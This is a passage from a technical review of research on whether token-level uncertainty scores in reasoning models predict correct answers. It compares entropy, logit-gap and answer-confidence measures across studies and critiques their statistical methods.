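| Gemma 4-E4B | 0.656 / 0.776 | 0.655 / 0.775 | 0.666 / 0.774 | 0.667 / 0.775 |
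| Gemma 4-26B-A4B | 0.568 / 0.732 | 0.573 / 0.728 | 0.482 / 0.623 | 0.471 / 0.610 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.529 / 0.668 | 0.529 / 0.662 | 0.510 / 0.632 | 0.508 / 0.628 |
| Average | 0.615 / 0.740 | 0.615 / 0.733 | 0.532 / 0.664 | 0.528 / 0.659 |

The averages were better at identifying questions that a model tends to get right than at picking out its correct answers to a given question. This was true in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and score, but the 95 percent interval for the difference excluded zero in only 34 of them, and the 60 results are not independent because the four scores come from the same responses. Leaving out the questions that a model always or never got right narrowed the advantage overall and reversed it for Gemma 4-26B-A4B's logit gap, where the C-Index fell to 0.498, below the within-question AUROC of 0.568. The interval for that difference was too wide to rule out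 chance.

The choice of score made a large difference for some models. For both Qwen models and Gemma 4-26B-A4B, entropy and top log probability were at or slightly below chance within questions, whereas the logit gap and self-certainty ranged from 0.568 to 0.674. All four scores did about equally well for Gemma 4-E4B, and none did much better than chance for GPT-OSS-20B. A developer who tested mean entropy on Gemma 4-E4B and then used it to choose among answers from Qwen3-32B would be choosing almost at random.

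The logit gap's advantage doesn't depend on very unlikely tokens. In a separate set of responses, Zhou and colleagues replaced the twentieth most likely token with others ranked from third to hundredth. The average within-question AUROC was 0.614 with the third token and rose only to 0.626 with the hundredth. The logarithm may matter more than the comparison token's rank. If the top token's probability rises from 0.999 to 0.99999 and a single runner-up has the rest, entropy falls from 0.008 to 0.0001 nats, which is trivial beside the 1.5 nats of an uncertain token. But the log-probability gap between the two tokens grows from 6.9 to 11.5. Average log gaps can therefore reflect differences among routine tokens that barely affect average entropy. This would explain the results for the Qwen models, but not why entropy works just as well for Gemma 4-E4B.

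### Which tokens move the average

The mix of words, symbols and digits also affects a trace's score, because the differences in certainty that Zhou and colleagues measured between them are large:

| Type of token | Share of all tokens | Mean entropy (nats) | Mean logit gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-like text | 42% | 0.535 | 14.6 |
| Formatting and punctuation | 23% | 0.238 | 18.5 |
| Mathematical symbols | 20% | 0.163 | 19.6 |
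| Digits | 15% | 0.047 | 23.1 |

A logit gap of 23 between the most likely token and the twentieth means the first is about ten billion times as likely. Most of the arithmetic is in the digits, but they contribute very little to the mean entropy.

Entropy also drops steeply after the first token of a word. In two-token words, the mean entropy was 0.447 nats for the first token and 0.050 for the second. In three-token words, the means were 0.545, 0.083 and 0.034 for the first, second and third tokens.

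Correcting for the mix of tokens helps a little. Zhou and colleagues averaged the logit gap within each of the four token types, then weighted the types equally. Across the five models, this raised the average within-question AUROC from 0.615 to 0.626 and the C-Index from 0.738 to 0.760. Leaving out digits and a few unclassified tokens improved within-question ranking in eight or nine of 15 settings, depending on the score, with average gains of less than 0.01. If token type were the main reason for the weak results, these corrections should have helped much more.

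Some words do coincide with a drop in confidence. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, 2026) studied a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", the model's confidence fell 1.0 to 1.3 standard deviations below the trace's mean and took about 50 tokens to recover. The dips had the same shape in correct and incorrect traces, but incorrect traces contained more of these words: 6.7 per thousand tokens against 5.8 on MATH500. This difference of about one dip per thousand tokens can shift a trace's average confidence only slightly.

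### Why mean entropy looked better in another experiment

Ding and colleagues reached a much more favorable conclusion about mean entropy. They sampled 20 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to each MATH500 question. Mean entropy was 0.371 nats for incorrect responses and 0.177 for correct ones. It detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.724 for the largest jump in entropy between neighboring tokens and 0.677 for the highest entropy at any single token, even though averaging dilutes brief moments of high uncertainty.

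Pooling explains much of the difference from Zhou and colleagues' results. The 0.746 was calculated across responses to all the questions together. When Zhou and colleagues pooled their data the same way, negative entropy had an average AUROC of 0.707, and 0.736 for Qwen3-8B, although for that model it was at chance among responses to the same question.

Two other experiments, both on the same distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, show a similar gap. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) took one response per question. Average self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.703 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Mallappa sampled 16 responses to each of 300 GSM8K questions and compared only responses to the same question. An almost identical score then had an AUROC of 0.595, which fell to about chance after a correction for trace length.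 The experiments also differed in temperature and token limits, so pooling responses across questions may not explain the whole gap.

Ding and colleagues also compared correct and incorrect responses to the same question. Of the 500 questions, 463 had both kinds of response, and on 88 percent of these the incorrect responses had the higher mean entropy. Pooling can't explain this result, because each comparison is within a single question. The within-question AUROC could still be well below 0.88, because the 88 percent figure compares averages over all the responses of each kind, and averaging removes much of the noise in individual responses. For example, if a question had ten responses of each kind and their scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the incorrect responses would have the higher average 89 percent of the time with an AUROC of only 0.65.

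Even 0.65 would be well above the 0.50 that Zhou and colleagues found for entropy in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. Question difficulty is probably not the main reason for the difference, because both comparisons leave out questions that a model always or never gets right, and Mallappa's result on GSM8K shows that easy questions don't guarantee a strong signal.

The choice of model could be a reason. Qwen2.5-Math-7B writes much shorter solutions than the reasoning models, and Ding and colleagues capped them at 3,072 tokens. A few uncertain tokens have more effect on the average when the trace is short. Grünefeld and colleagues also found large differences between models on the same questions. On GSM8K, average self-certainty had an AUROC of 0.491 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was not specially trained for reasoning, and 0.728 for Qwen3-0.6B, which was. The differences were smaller on ProntoQA, a set of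 logic puzzles, where all five of their models scored between 0.549 and 0.615.

Sampling temperature may matter at least as much. Ding and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, where unlikely tokens come up fairly often and can derail a solution. In their main experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 48 percent of MATH500 right at that temperature and 67 percent at 0.25, so the lower temperature removed more than a third of its errors. Such errors are likely to show up in the trace's probability and entropy, because the model has to continue from text that it would rarely have written. Consistent with this, wrong responses had the highest entropy on questions that the model usually answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues sampled at 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, which would prevent many of these errors. Running Qwen3-8B on MATH500 at temperatures of 0.6 and 1 and comparing responses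 within each question would separate the effect of temperature from that of the model.

### Ranking and calibration in reasoning models

A reasoning model may have better calibrated scores without being better at detecting its own errors. In *Mind the Gap*, Testoni and Calixto (2026) tested two reasoning models on medical exam questions and compared the average token log probability with the total log probability of the response.

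| Model and score | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, average | 0.661 | 0.168 | 0.142 |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B, total | 0.686 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| s1.1-32B, average | 0.735 | 0.159 | 0.143 |
| s1.1-32B, total | 0.773 | 0.128 | 0.140 |

With the total log probability, DeepSeek-R1-70B had a better ECE than s1.1-32B but a worse AUROC, so a hospital that chose by calibration alone would get the model whose errors are harder to find. Answer entropy over ten samples had an AUROC of 0.837 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.861 for s1.1-32B, far better than either single-response score.

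The total also outperformed the average for both models on all three measures. This result counts against the usual argument that averaging improves a score by removing the effect of length. The total may do better because it penalizes long responses.

In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) measured the effect of reasoning more directly. They gave more than 50 models tasks with long answers that a program can check piece by piece, such as multiplying matrices. They compared ordinary models with reasoning versions of the same size and architecture, and tested the ordinary models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They computed their scores only from the tokens of the final answer, so the results show how reasoning affects confidence in that answer, but not how well an average over the reasoning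 works as an error signal.

Reasoning improved precision (the share of answer parts that were correct) by 78.2 percent and ECE by 60.8 percent, but it reduced AUROC by 23.3 percent. These are relative changes, so an AUROC of 0.80 would fall to 0.61. The improvement in ECE came from the higher precision. Once Amit and colleagues accounted for precision, reasoning had no significant further effect on calibration (p = 0.567). For example, if a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 and its accuracy rises from 55 to 90 percent, its ECE falls from 0.40 to 0.05 even though its confidence scores stay the same.

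Reasoning could lower the AUROC without making the scores less informative about individual answers, because the main AUROC in this study pools parts of many different outputs. An ordinary model may do well on easy tasks and badly on hard ones, which gives a score many pairs that are simple to rank. If reasoning helps mostly on the hard tasks, those pairs become rarer and the pooled AUROC can fall even if ranking within each output stays the same. Amit and colleagues also calculated AUROC within single outputs, and for many models it was only 0.45 to 0.70 on individual items such as matrix entries. Comparing the paired models on that measure would show whether reasoning itself weakens the signal.

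## How the signal changes along the trace

A trace average ignores where in the trace the uncertainty occurs. Researchers have tried to use that information by scoring only a prefix (the opening part of the trace), scoring only the end, or describing how uncertainty changes along the trace, such as whether it falls steadily. Scoring a prefix gives a prediction before the model has finished, and the opening tokens help to identify hard questions. The closing tokens are better for comparing attempts at the same question. The evidence for using the pattern of change is more mixed.

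### The first and last thousand tokens

Zhou and colleagues compared equally long windows from the two ends of the same traces. They averaged the logit gap over the first 1,000 tokens, the last 1,000 tokens and the full trace. These are the averages over their five models and three datasets:

| Part of the trace | Within-question AUROC | Cross-question C-Index |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 tokens | 0.500 | 0.723 |
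| Last 1,000 tokens | 0.626 | 0.731 |
| Full trace | 0.615 | 0.740 |

Signals from the first 1,000 tokens, about a tenth of an average trace, rank questions by difficulty almost as well as signals from the full trace. They are no better than chance at predicting which attempt at a question will succeed, with AUROCs between 0.489 and 0.514 for all five models. Bulut's probe showed the same pattern after four tokens. One plausible reason is that attempts at the same question start similarly, by restating the problem and choosing a method, and errors come later.

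Zhou and colleagues use the opening tokens to decide how many answers to sample, because these tokens are available before the model has generated most of its reasoning. They are no better than the closing tokens at identifying hard questions.

The two abilities respond differently to the length of the window. With prefixes, the C-Index rises from 0.578 at 100 tokens to 0.691 at 500 and 0.735 at 2,000, then changes little. At the end of the trace, shorter windows are slightly better for comparing attempts. The within-question AUROC is 0.639 for the last 100 tokens, 0.624 for the last 2,000 and 0.611 for the last 30,000, which covers 98 percent of the traces in full. When Zhou and colleagues measured windows as fractions of the trace, the last 5 percent scored highest, at 0.651.

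These gains are modest and don't appear in every model. Scoring only the last 1,000 tokens raised the within-question AUROC from 0.529 to 0.584 for GPT-OSS-20B but lowered it from 0.568 to 0.533 for Gemma 4-26B-A4B. The effect also varies by token score. Negative entropy improved from 0.532 to 0.589, with gains in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset, whereas the logit gap improved in only nine. Much of entropy's poor performance over full traces therefore comes from the earlier text, although it remains below the logit gap even at the end.

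The last 1,000 tokens usually include the final answer, so the answer might have produced the improvement. Zhou and colleagues removed the answer tokens, and the AUROC hardly changed, from 0.626 to 0.628. They also divided the summary that a model writes after its reasoning into quarters. The first three had AUROCs of 0.537, 0.535 and 0.568, and the last had 0.621. The content of a summary changes as it goes on, so this comparison can't separate the effect of position from the effect of content.

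### Commitment points

Thoria and colleagues use prefixes of the trace to argue that reasoning fails in two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong approach early, and the later tokens only add noise. Under persistent uncertainty, it never settles, so later text keeps adding information. They define the commitment point as the position where the signals best predict failure.

To look for such points, they compute five quantities at each token:

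- the entropy
- the margin between the two highest probabilities
- the negative log probability of the top token
- the number of tokens needed to reach a total probability of 0.9
- the share of candidate tokens that are at least 90 percent as likely as the top one

The mean and maximum of each quantity give ten features. A logistic regression, which is a simple statistical classifier, learns to predict failure from these features, and the researchers score its predictions on questions they left out of its training. They repeat this for the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and compare each prefix with the full trace:

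Δ(T) = PR-AUC(first T tokens) − PR-AUC(full trace)

A model-dataset pair counts as committed failure if the best prefix beats the full trace, and as persistent uncertainty if no prefix does. The label therefore applies to the pair's answers as a whole, not to individual mistakes.

Of the 23 combinations in the main analysis, Thoria and colleagues classified 14 as committed and nine as persistent. Gemma4-31B on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, is one of the clearest committed cases. Using only the first 256 tokens gave a PR-AUC of 0.430, compared with 0.374 for the full trace, and the 95 percent interval for the gain excluded zero. For Llama-3.1-8B on MATH500, a persistent case, every prefix had a lower PR-AUC than the full trace, by 0.060 at 128 tokens and by 0.005 at 2,048.

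Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 of the 23 combinations. A prefix beat the full trace in all 14 committed cases, and in six of the nine persistent cases no prefix did. Their p-value of 0.00024 assumes that each prediction had an even chance of failing. But the predictions for the 14 committed cases could not have failed, because those cases were classified as committed on the basis that a prefix beat the full trace. Only the nine persistent cases could have contradicted the theory, and three of them did, though by margins that Thoria and colleagues consider too small to matter.

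Choosing the best of six prefixes after seeing the results also biases the analysis toward finding committed failure. For a weak case, Thoria and colleagues require a bootstrap probability above 0.8 that the prefix is better. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. If prefixes and full traces were equally good, a single comparison would pass this test about 20 percent of the time, and at least one of six independent comparisons would pass about 74 percent of the time (1 − 0.8⁶). The prefixes overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 20 percent. The average gain in the committed cases was only 0.013, which this kind of selection could easily produce. Choosing the prefix on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would remove this bias.

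The boundary between the committed and persistent groups is also unclear, since two results fall on opposite sides of it even though neither is distinguishable from zero. Qwen3.5-2B on GSM8K counts as committed with a best gain of 0.005 (interval −0.036 to +0.045). Qwen3.5-9B on GPQA-Diamond counts as persistent, although its first 400 tokens beat the full trace by 0.029 (interval −0.093 to +0.156).

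The researchers left out ten other combinations. Four used questions from a law school admission test, which was outside the study's scope. They excluded others because too few failures remained after they cut the text that followed the final answer, or because the failure rate was outside the range of 15 to 60 percent and the AUROC was below 0.55. Requiring enough failures is reasonable, since PR-AUC is unstable without them, and adding back two combinations that lacked them changed the count only to 22 of 25. The AUROC rule is more concerning because it removes cases in which the signals didn't work. The findings therefore apply to settings where token scores already predict failure to some degree.

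Thoria and colleagues sampled one response per question, so their results can't show whether the model had committed to a mistake or the question looked hard from the start. Zhou and colleagues' data suggest the second explanation. Negative entropy ranked questions by difficulty better over the first 1,000 tokens than over the full trace, with a C-Index of 0.708 compared with 0.664. Thoria and colleagues call this pattern committed failure, but here it appears in a measure of question difficulty. When Zhou and colleagues used the logit gap to compare attempts at the same question, the first 1,000 tokens performed no better than chance.

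The two studies may not be fully comparable, because Thoria and colleagues' traces seem to have been much shorter. In several combinations, the 2,048-token prefix had exactly the same PR-AUC as the full trace, which suggests that few traces were longer than that. A 512-token prefix could then cover a quarter of the trace or more, giving a real early commitment more time to appear. Sampling many responses per question and repeating the analysis within questions would settle whether such a commitment does appear in the prefix.

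### Whether answer entropy falls steadily

Zhao (2026), in *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, tracks answer entropy instead of token entropy as the reasoning proceeds. The model writes one trace, which a program divides into steps. The model then continues the trace five times from the end of each step, writing at most 150 tokens each time. Zhao measures the entropy of the five resulting answers at each step. The entropy is zero if all five answers agree, 0.50 nats if they split four to one, and 1.61 nats if all five differ.

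Zhao calls a curve monotone if it never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. This report calls such curves "steadily falling", although a flat curve also qualifies. Zhao compares this property with the total drop, meaning the first value minus the last. Four invented curves show how the measures differ:

| Curve | Entropy after each step | Steadily falling | Number of rises | Total drop | Final entropy |
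|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 0, 0 | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1.61, 0.95, 0.50, 0 | Yes | 0 | 1.61 | 0 |
| C | 1.61, 0.50, 0.95, 0 | No | 1 | 1.61 | 0 |
| D | 1.61, 1.33, 1.33, 0.95 | Yes | 0 | 0.66 | 0.95 |

Curves B and C fall by the same total amount, but C changes direction along the way. Curve D counts as steadily falling even though the answers still disagree at the end.

Zhao tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model without specialized reasoning training, on 300 GSM8K problems. The model solved 68.8 percent of the problems where the curve fell steadily and 46.8 percent of the rest. The total drop was almost unrelated to correctness, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1. Zhao concluded that the shape of the curve matters rather than the size of the drop.

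The 21.9-point gap is probably an overestimate. When Zhao repeated the experiment with three other random seeds, the gap averaged 9.1 points and ranged from 5.2 to 13.8. It was 11.5 points on all 1,319 GSM8K test problems and 33.3 on MATH500. The model's overall accuracy was 63 percent on the 300 problems but about 90 percent on the full set. A random sample of 300 would almost never differ that much by chance, so the two runs probably differed in some other way.

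The method uses about 1,500 tokens per question, an eighth as many as sampling 40 full traces. Sampling only three full traces uses even fewer, about 830. When Zhao did this and kept the 73.7 percent of questions with the most agreement, accuracy on those questions was 70.6 percent, compared with 68.8 percent for questions with steadily falling curves.

### Cochran's reproduction

Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, repeated the experiment on the complete GSM8K and MATH500 test sets. Cochran preregistered the study, meaning that the hypotheses and criteria for success were on public record before the main runs began. It covered three standard models and one distilled reasoning model, whose curves almost never fell steadily. The results for the standard models were:

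| Model and dataset | Accuracy | Share of curves falling steadily | Accuracy gap (95% interval) | Correlation of total drop with correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 84.6% | 56.3% | 9.6 points (5.6 to 13.8) | −0.018 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 50.5% | 14.6% | 27.5 points (16.6 to 38.5) | +0.414 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 46.6% | 69.3% | 20.7 points (15.0 to 26.7) | +0.030 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH500 | 8.5% | 30.2% | 7.5 points (1.1 to 14.1) | +0.163 |
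| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 79.3% | 51.1% | 21.9 points (17.8 to 26.4) | +0.126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 30.9% | 15.7% | 21.9 points (9.2 to 33.0) | +0.370 |

Steadily falling curves were associated with higher accuracy in all six cases, confirming that part of Zhao's finding. For Qwen2.5-7B, the accuracy gaps were close to Zhao's full-dataset results, even though Cochran used different software, a higher sampling temperature for the main trace and a different rule for dividing it into steps.

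The claim about the total drop did not generalize. Cochran had decided in advance to count it as confirmed where the correlation was between −0.10 and +0.10. Only two of the six standard cases met this criterion, and neither of the two cases with the distilled model did. One of the two that met it was Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, the only setting in which Zhao had measured the total drop.

The datasets may differ because their curves start at different heights. On easy questions, the five answers often agree from the first step, as in curve A. The total drop is then zero even though the answer is probably right, which weakens any link between a large drop and correctness. On hard questions, most curves start high, so the total drop depends mainly on how low they end.

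Cochran's other comparisons also suggest that the end of the entropy curve is more informative than its shape. Final-step entropy had a higher AUROC than the steadily falling label in all eight combinations of model and dataset. This comparison was not part of the registered plan, and it puts the label at a disadvantage because a yes-or-no label leaves many answers tied. The number of rises allows a fairer comparison, since it also describes shape but can take many values. Its AUROC was higher than the label's in all eight combinations, but lower than that of final-step entropy in seven.

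A yes-or-no label can show a large accuracy gap and still be poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. From the figures in the table, the label's AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B is about 0.59 on GSM8K and 0.57 on MATH500. The AUROC is lower on MATH500, despite the much larger accuracy gap, because only 15 percent of the curves there fell steadily and the label can't rank the other 85 percent against each other.

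Part of the advantage of final-step entropy comes from how Cochran scored the answers. Cochran graded the most common answer among the last five continuations and calculated the final entropy from the same five. When Cochran instead graded the answer in the original trace, on a sample of about 100 MATH500 problems, the AUROC of final-step entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the number of rises stayed at 0.660 and the label at 0.541. Final-step entropy was still the best predictor, but its lead over the number of rises was much smaller.

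Truncation of the main trace doesn't explain the correlation between total entropy drop and correctness. It was another possible cause because the 600-token limit cut off 36 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's MATH500 traces. Hard questions tend to have longer traces, and an unfinished trace may still have high entropy, so small drops would go with wrong answers. When Cochran raised the limit to 1,280 tokens, only 3.2 percent of traces were unfinished, and the correlation became stronger, with a 95 percent interval from 0.423 to 0.568.

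The number of rises tells us more about correctness than their size. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B was right 88.8 percent of the time with no rises, 84.2 percent with one, 69.9 percent with two and 47.1 percent with three or more. Among curves with at least one rise, the size of the largest had little or no correlation with correctness in any of the eight cases, which matches Zhao's earlier finding.

Some rises in entropy are only sampling noise. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers and the next step changes nothing. Five sampled continuations will split five to zero 6 percent of the time, four to one 31 percent of the time and three to two 63 percent of the time, so the measured entropy will rise by chance after the next step about 25 percent of the time. A curve with more steps has more chances to rise this way, so whether it counts as steadily falling depends partly on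 how a program divides the text into steps. Cochran's program divided the text at blank lines, but Mistral-7B often put its steps on consecutive lines. Its GSM8K curves had a median of only three points, which helps to explain why so many of them fell steadily.

Zhao reported that changing the tolerance from 0 to 0.10 nats made no difference, but this was almost inevitable with five samples. The possible entropies of five answers are 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 and 1.61. The closest two are 0.105 apart, so any rise from one value to another exceeds the 0.10 tolerance. Other values can occur only at steps where some continuations gave no readable answer.

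Both studies used one main trace per question, so their results, like those of Thoria and colleagues, may partly reflect question difficulty. Zhao tried to control for this using the agreement among three samples and the lengths of the question and the trace. The odds of a correct answer were still about 2.4 times as high for steadily falling curves. But agreement among three samples is only a rough measure of difficulty, so difficulty could still explain the result.

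Entropy may also not fall steadily in reasoning models. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tracked answer entropy in Qwen3-4B-Thinking and found that it stayed high while the model explored different answers, then collapsed abruptly. With only five samples per step, a long uncertain phase would produce many rises by chance, even in a trace that ends with a confident and correct answer.

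### Spikes in token entropy

Shape can also be measured from token entropy alone, with no extra continuations. Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *EDIS*, count two kinds of instability. A burst is a position where entropy rises by more than a threshold τ_b over the next w tokens. A rebound is a position where entropy exceeds its lowest earlier value by more than a threshold τ_r. Their Entropy Dynamics Instability Score (EDIS) combines the counts with the variance of the token entropies:

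EDIS = ½ (bursts + rebounds) × (1 + variance)

A higher EDIS score is meant to indicate an error. On 26,356 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B to problems from four mathematics benchmarks, EDIS had an AUROC of 0.804, compared with 0.673 for mean entropy. When the responses were ranked by EDIS, 91.1 percent of the best-scoring tenth were correct, compared with 61.0 percent when they were ranked by mean entropy.

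These figures pool different questions, benchmarks and temperatures, so they partly reflect differences in difficulty. But EDIS also helped when Zhu, Wu and colleagues compared responses to the same question. They sampled 128 responses per question and kept the eight with the lowest scores. Those eight had an average accuracy of 54.5 percent, compared with 29.9 percent for eight unselected responses. For the stronger Qwen3-4B-Instruct, accuracy rose only from 58.8 to 62.2 percent.

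It is less clear that the order of the tokens is responsible. Many tokens, such as the later pieces of a word, have an entropy close to zero. Once a trace contains one of them, the lowest earlier value stays close to zero for the rest of the trace. From then on, the rebound count is the number of tokens with an entropy above τ_r, and shuffling the tokens would barely change it. This half of the score mostly measures the number of high-entropy tokens, not whether the model's confidence rose and then fell.

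The counts also grow with length, because EDIS doesn't divide them by the number of tokens. If 5 percent of tokens are rebounds, a 400-token solution has 20 and an 800-token solution has 40, even though the two are equally stable. Since wrong answers are often longer, some of the improvement over mean entropy may come from length. Zhu, Wu and colleagues note that the thresholds and window size need adjusting for each new model.

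*ERR+* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite pattern. Token entropy dropped more often and by larger amounts in correct traces than in incorrect ones, and the paper's training method rewards these drops when the final answer is correct. But a trace with many drops must also have many spikes, if both are measured by total size, because the sum of all rises minus the sum of all drops equals the last entropy minus the first, which is at most a few nats. For example, if the drops in a long trace add up to 500 nats and entropy goes from 1 to 0, the rises must add up to 499.

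The two findings could both be true if they concern different timescales. Jiang and colleagues plot running averages over many tokens, using traces on the 2024 AIME problems. Entropy declines more sharply in correct traces than in incorrect ones as the reasoning proceeds. It can decline this way with few abrupt changes from one token to the next. The sharper decline could also reflect problem difficulty, because the dataset-wide curves combine correct traces from all the problems, and easier problems contribute more of them.

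## Confidence in the final answer after the reasoning is written

After a model has written its reasoning, the tokens of its final answer usually have a probability close to 1, whether the answer is right or wrong, because the reasoning has already made that answer almost certain to come next. In some models, these tokens' scores still rank right answers above wrong ones more often than chance.

### Why the probability saturates

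The chance that a model gives answer a to question x is a sum over every line of reasoning r that it might write:

P(a | x) = Σ P(r | x) · P(a | x, r)

P(r | x) is the probability that the model writes reasoning r given input x, and P(a | x, r) is the probability that it then gives answer a. The answer token's probability measures only P(a | x, r), and only for the reasoning the model has just written.

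Suppose a model has five equally likely traces. Three lead to answer A and two to answer B, and each trace ends by giving its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. The overall chance of A is

(3 × 0.99 + 2 × 0.01) / 5 = 0.598

The confidence read from any single trace is 0.99, even when the trace leads to B. If A is correct, right and wrong answers have the same score, so the within-question AUROC is 0.5.

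Entropy divides in the same way. The overall distribution over A and B has an entropy of 0.67 nats, but the entropy at the answer token is only 0.06 nats in each trace. The other 0.62 nats, or 92 percent of the uncertainty, comes from not knowing which trace the model will write. Sampling more traces captures this uncertainty only if one averages the probability of the same answer, such as A, across all of them. Averaging each trace's confidence in its own answer gives 0.99 again.

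Saturation alone doesn't make a score useless for ranking. What matters is whether the small remaining differences are related to correctness.

Reasoning models often reach their final answer long before they output it. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) tracked confidence in the final answer through the traces of several reasoning models, on a scale from 0 (confidence without any reasoning) to 1 (confidence after all of it). In GPT-OSS-20B's traces on MATH500, most values were close to 0 or 1, and in most traces the jump from low to high happened at a single sentence. Gemma 4-26B-A4B often reached its final answer after 13 to 23 percent of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43 to 68 percent.

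In *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026), five reasoning models wrote 41 to 52 percent of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. This measure includes traces in which the model dropped that answer and later returned to it.

### Disagreeing answers with high confidence

*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured saturation in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without specialized reasoning training. The model answered each of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions 64 times, writing about 600 tokens per response. For each response, Bahuguna calculated the difference in log probability between the option letter the model chose and the next most likely letter. A margin of 10 nats means the chosen letter was about 22,000 times as likely as the next.

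Bahuguna then looked at dissenting responses, which differed from the most common answer to the same question. On 69 questions set aside for a preregistered test, their median margin was 20.52 nats. The latest version of the paper gives the median as at least 20.4, because the interface returned only five alternatives per token, so some margins are lower bounds. A median of that size corresponds to odds of about 780 million to one. At least 75.5 percent of these responses had margins above 10 nats.

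From this, Bahuguna concludes that the model is as committed to its answer when it dissents as when it agrees with the majority. The registered test can't establish that, because it only required dissenting responses to have a median margin above 15 nats and at least 60 percent of margins above 10. It would have passed even if majority answers had much larger margins. A dissenting answer also isn't necessarily an error, since this model was right only about a third of the time and the majority was often wrong.

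Across all questions, 82.0 percent of correct responses and 76.2 percent of incorrect ones had margins above 10 nats, a difference of 5.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 1.6 to 9.9). Among responses to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (interval −5.0 to +2.1).

A yes-or-no label for whether the margin is above 10 nats would have a pooled AUROC of 0.53 and a within-question AUROC of 0.49. The numerical margin could have a higher AUROC, because the label leaves about four fifths of the responses tied.

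### Reasoning raises confidence in wrong answers

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models without reasoning training, including Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o, more than 15,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU benchmark. They used two prompts, one asking only for the letter of the answer and the other asking for at least three steps of reasoning first. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option in all seven models, and the increase was larger for wrong choices than for right ones.

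Expected calibration error (ECE) got worse after reasoning in five of the seven models. It rose from 0.11 to 0.28 for Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 0.13 to 0.11 for GPT-4o, which also answered more questions correctly. To separate changes in confidence from changes in accuracy, Fu and colleagues looked only at questions on which a model chose the same option before and after reasoning. Accuracy on those questions stays the same, so any change in ECE comes from confidence. It rose in all seven models, including GPT-4o, where it went from 0.07 to 0.09.

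Confidence can increase more for wrong answers without making the ranking worse, because right answers usually start closer to 1 and have less room to rise. If reasoning moves a typical right answer from 0.95 to 0.99 and a typical wrong one from 0.70 to 0.90, the wrong answer gains five times as much probability. In log odds, though, the right answer gains more (1.65 compared with 1.35), and it still has the higher score. Fu and colleagues measured calibration but not AUROC, so their results show overconfidence but not how much ranking ability the models lost.

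*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that step-by-step prompts weakened several methods of detecting false answers.

The most direct evidence on ranking comes from models that answer questions about images. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) compares Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which answers directly, with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a version trained to reason. It calculates the probability and entropy of the answer tokens alone and measures ranking with the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

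| Benchmark | Answer probability, Instruct | Answer probability, Thinking | Answer-token entropy, Instruct | Answer-token entropy, Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet (identifying breeds) | 0.710 | 0.120 | 0.735 | 0.086 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 | 0.110 | 0.510 | 0.065 |
| MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | 0.450 | 0.357 | 0.479 | 0.403 |
| MathVista (visual mathematics) | 0.432 | 0.011 | 0.413 | −0.056 |

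The paper doesn't give AUROCs in its main results, but its rank correlations allow an estimate. For a model with accuracy a, a rank correlation ρ between score and correctness corresponds to

AUROC ≈ 0.5 + ρ / √(12a(1 − a))

On MathVista, the Thinking model was right 80.3 percent of the time. The correlations with correctness were −0.049 for answer probability and −0.084 for negated entropy, which give AUROCs of about 0.46 and 0.44. On MMMU-Pro, the same calculation gives 0.68 for both. The formula assumes that no scores are tied, and ties would bring the estimates closer to 0.5. The correlations also have no confidence intervals, so the MathVista values are weak evidence that the signals rank answers worse than chance.

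The Instruct and Thinking models have different weights, so training could account for some of the decline. But prompting the Instruct model to reason also lowered the ratio for answer probability, from 0.432 to 0.219 on MathVista.

Welch and colleagues attribute the decline to "implicit answer conditioning", in which reasoning that already contains or implies an answer makes that answer more predictable. They tested this on 3,900 OK-VQA responses in which the Instruct model's reasoning mentioned its eventual answer. When they masked those mentions and recalculated the probability of the same answer, the ratio rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the model's 0.498 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

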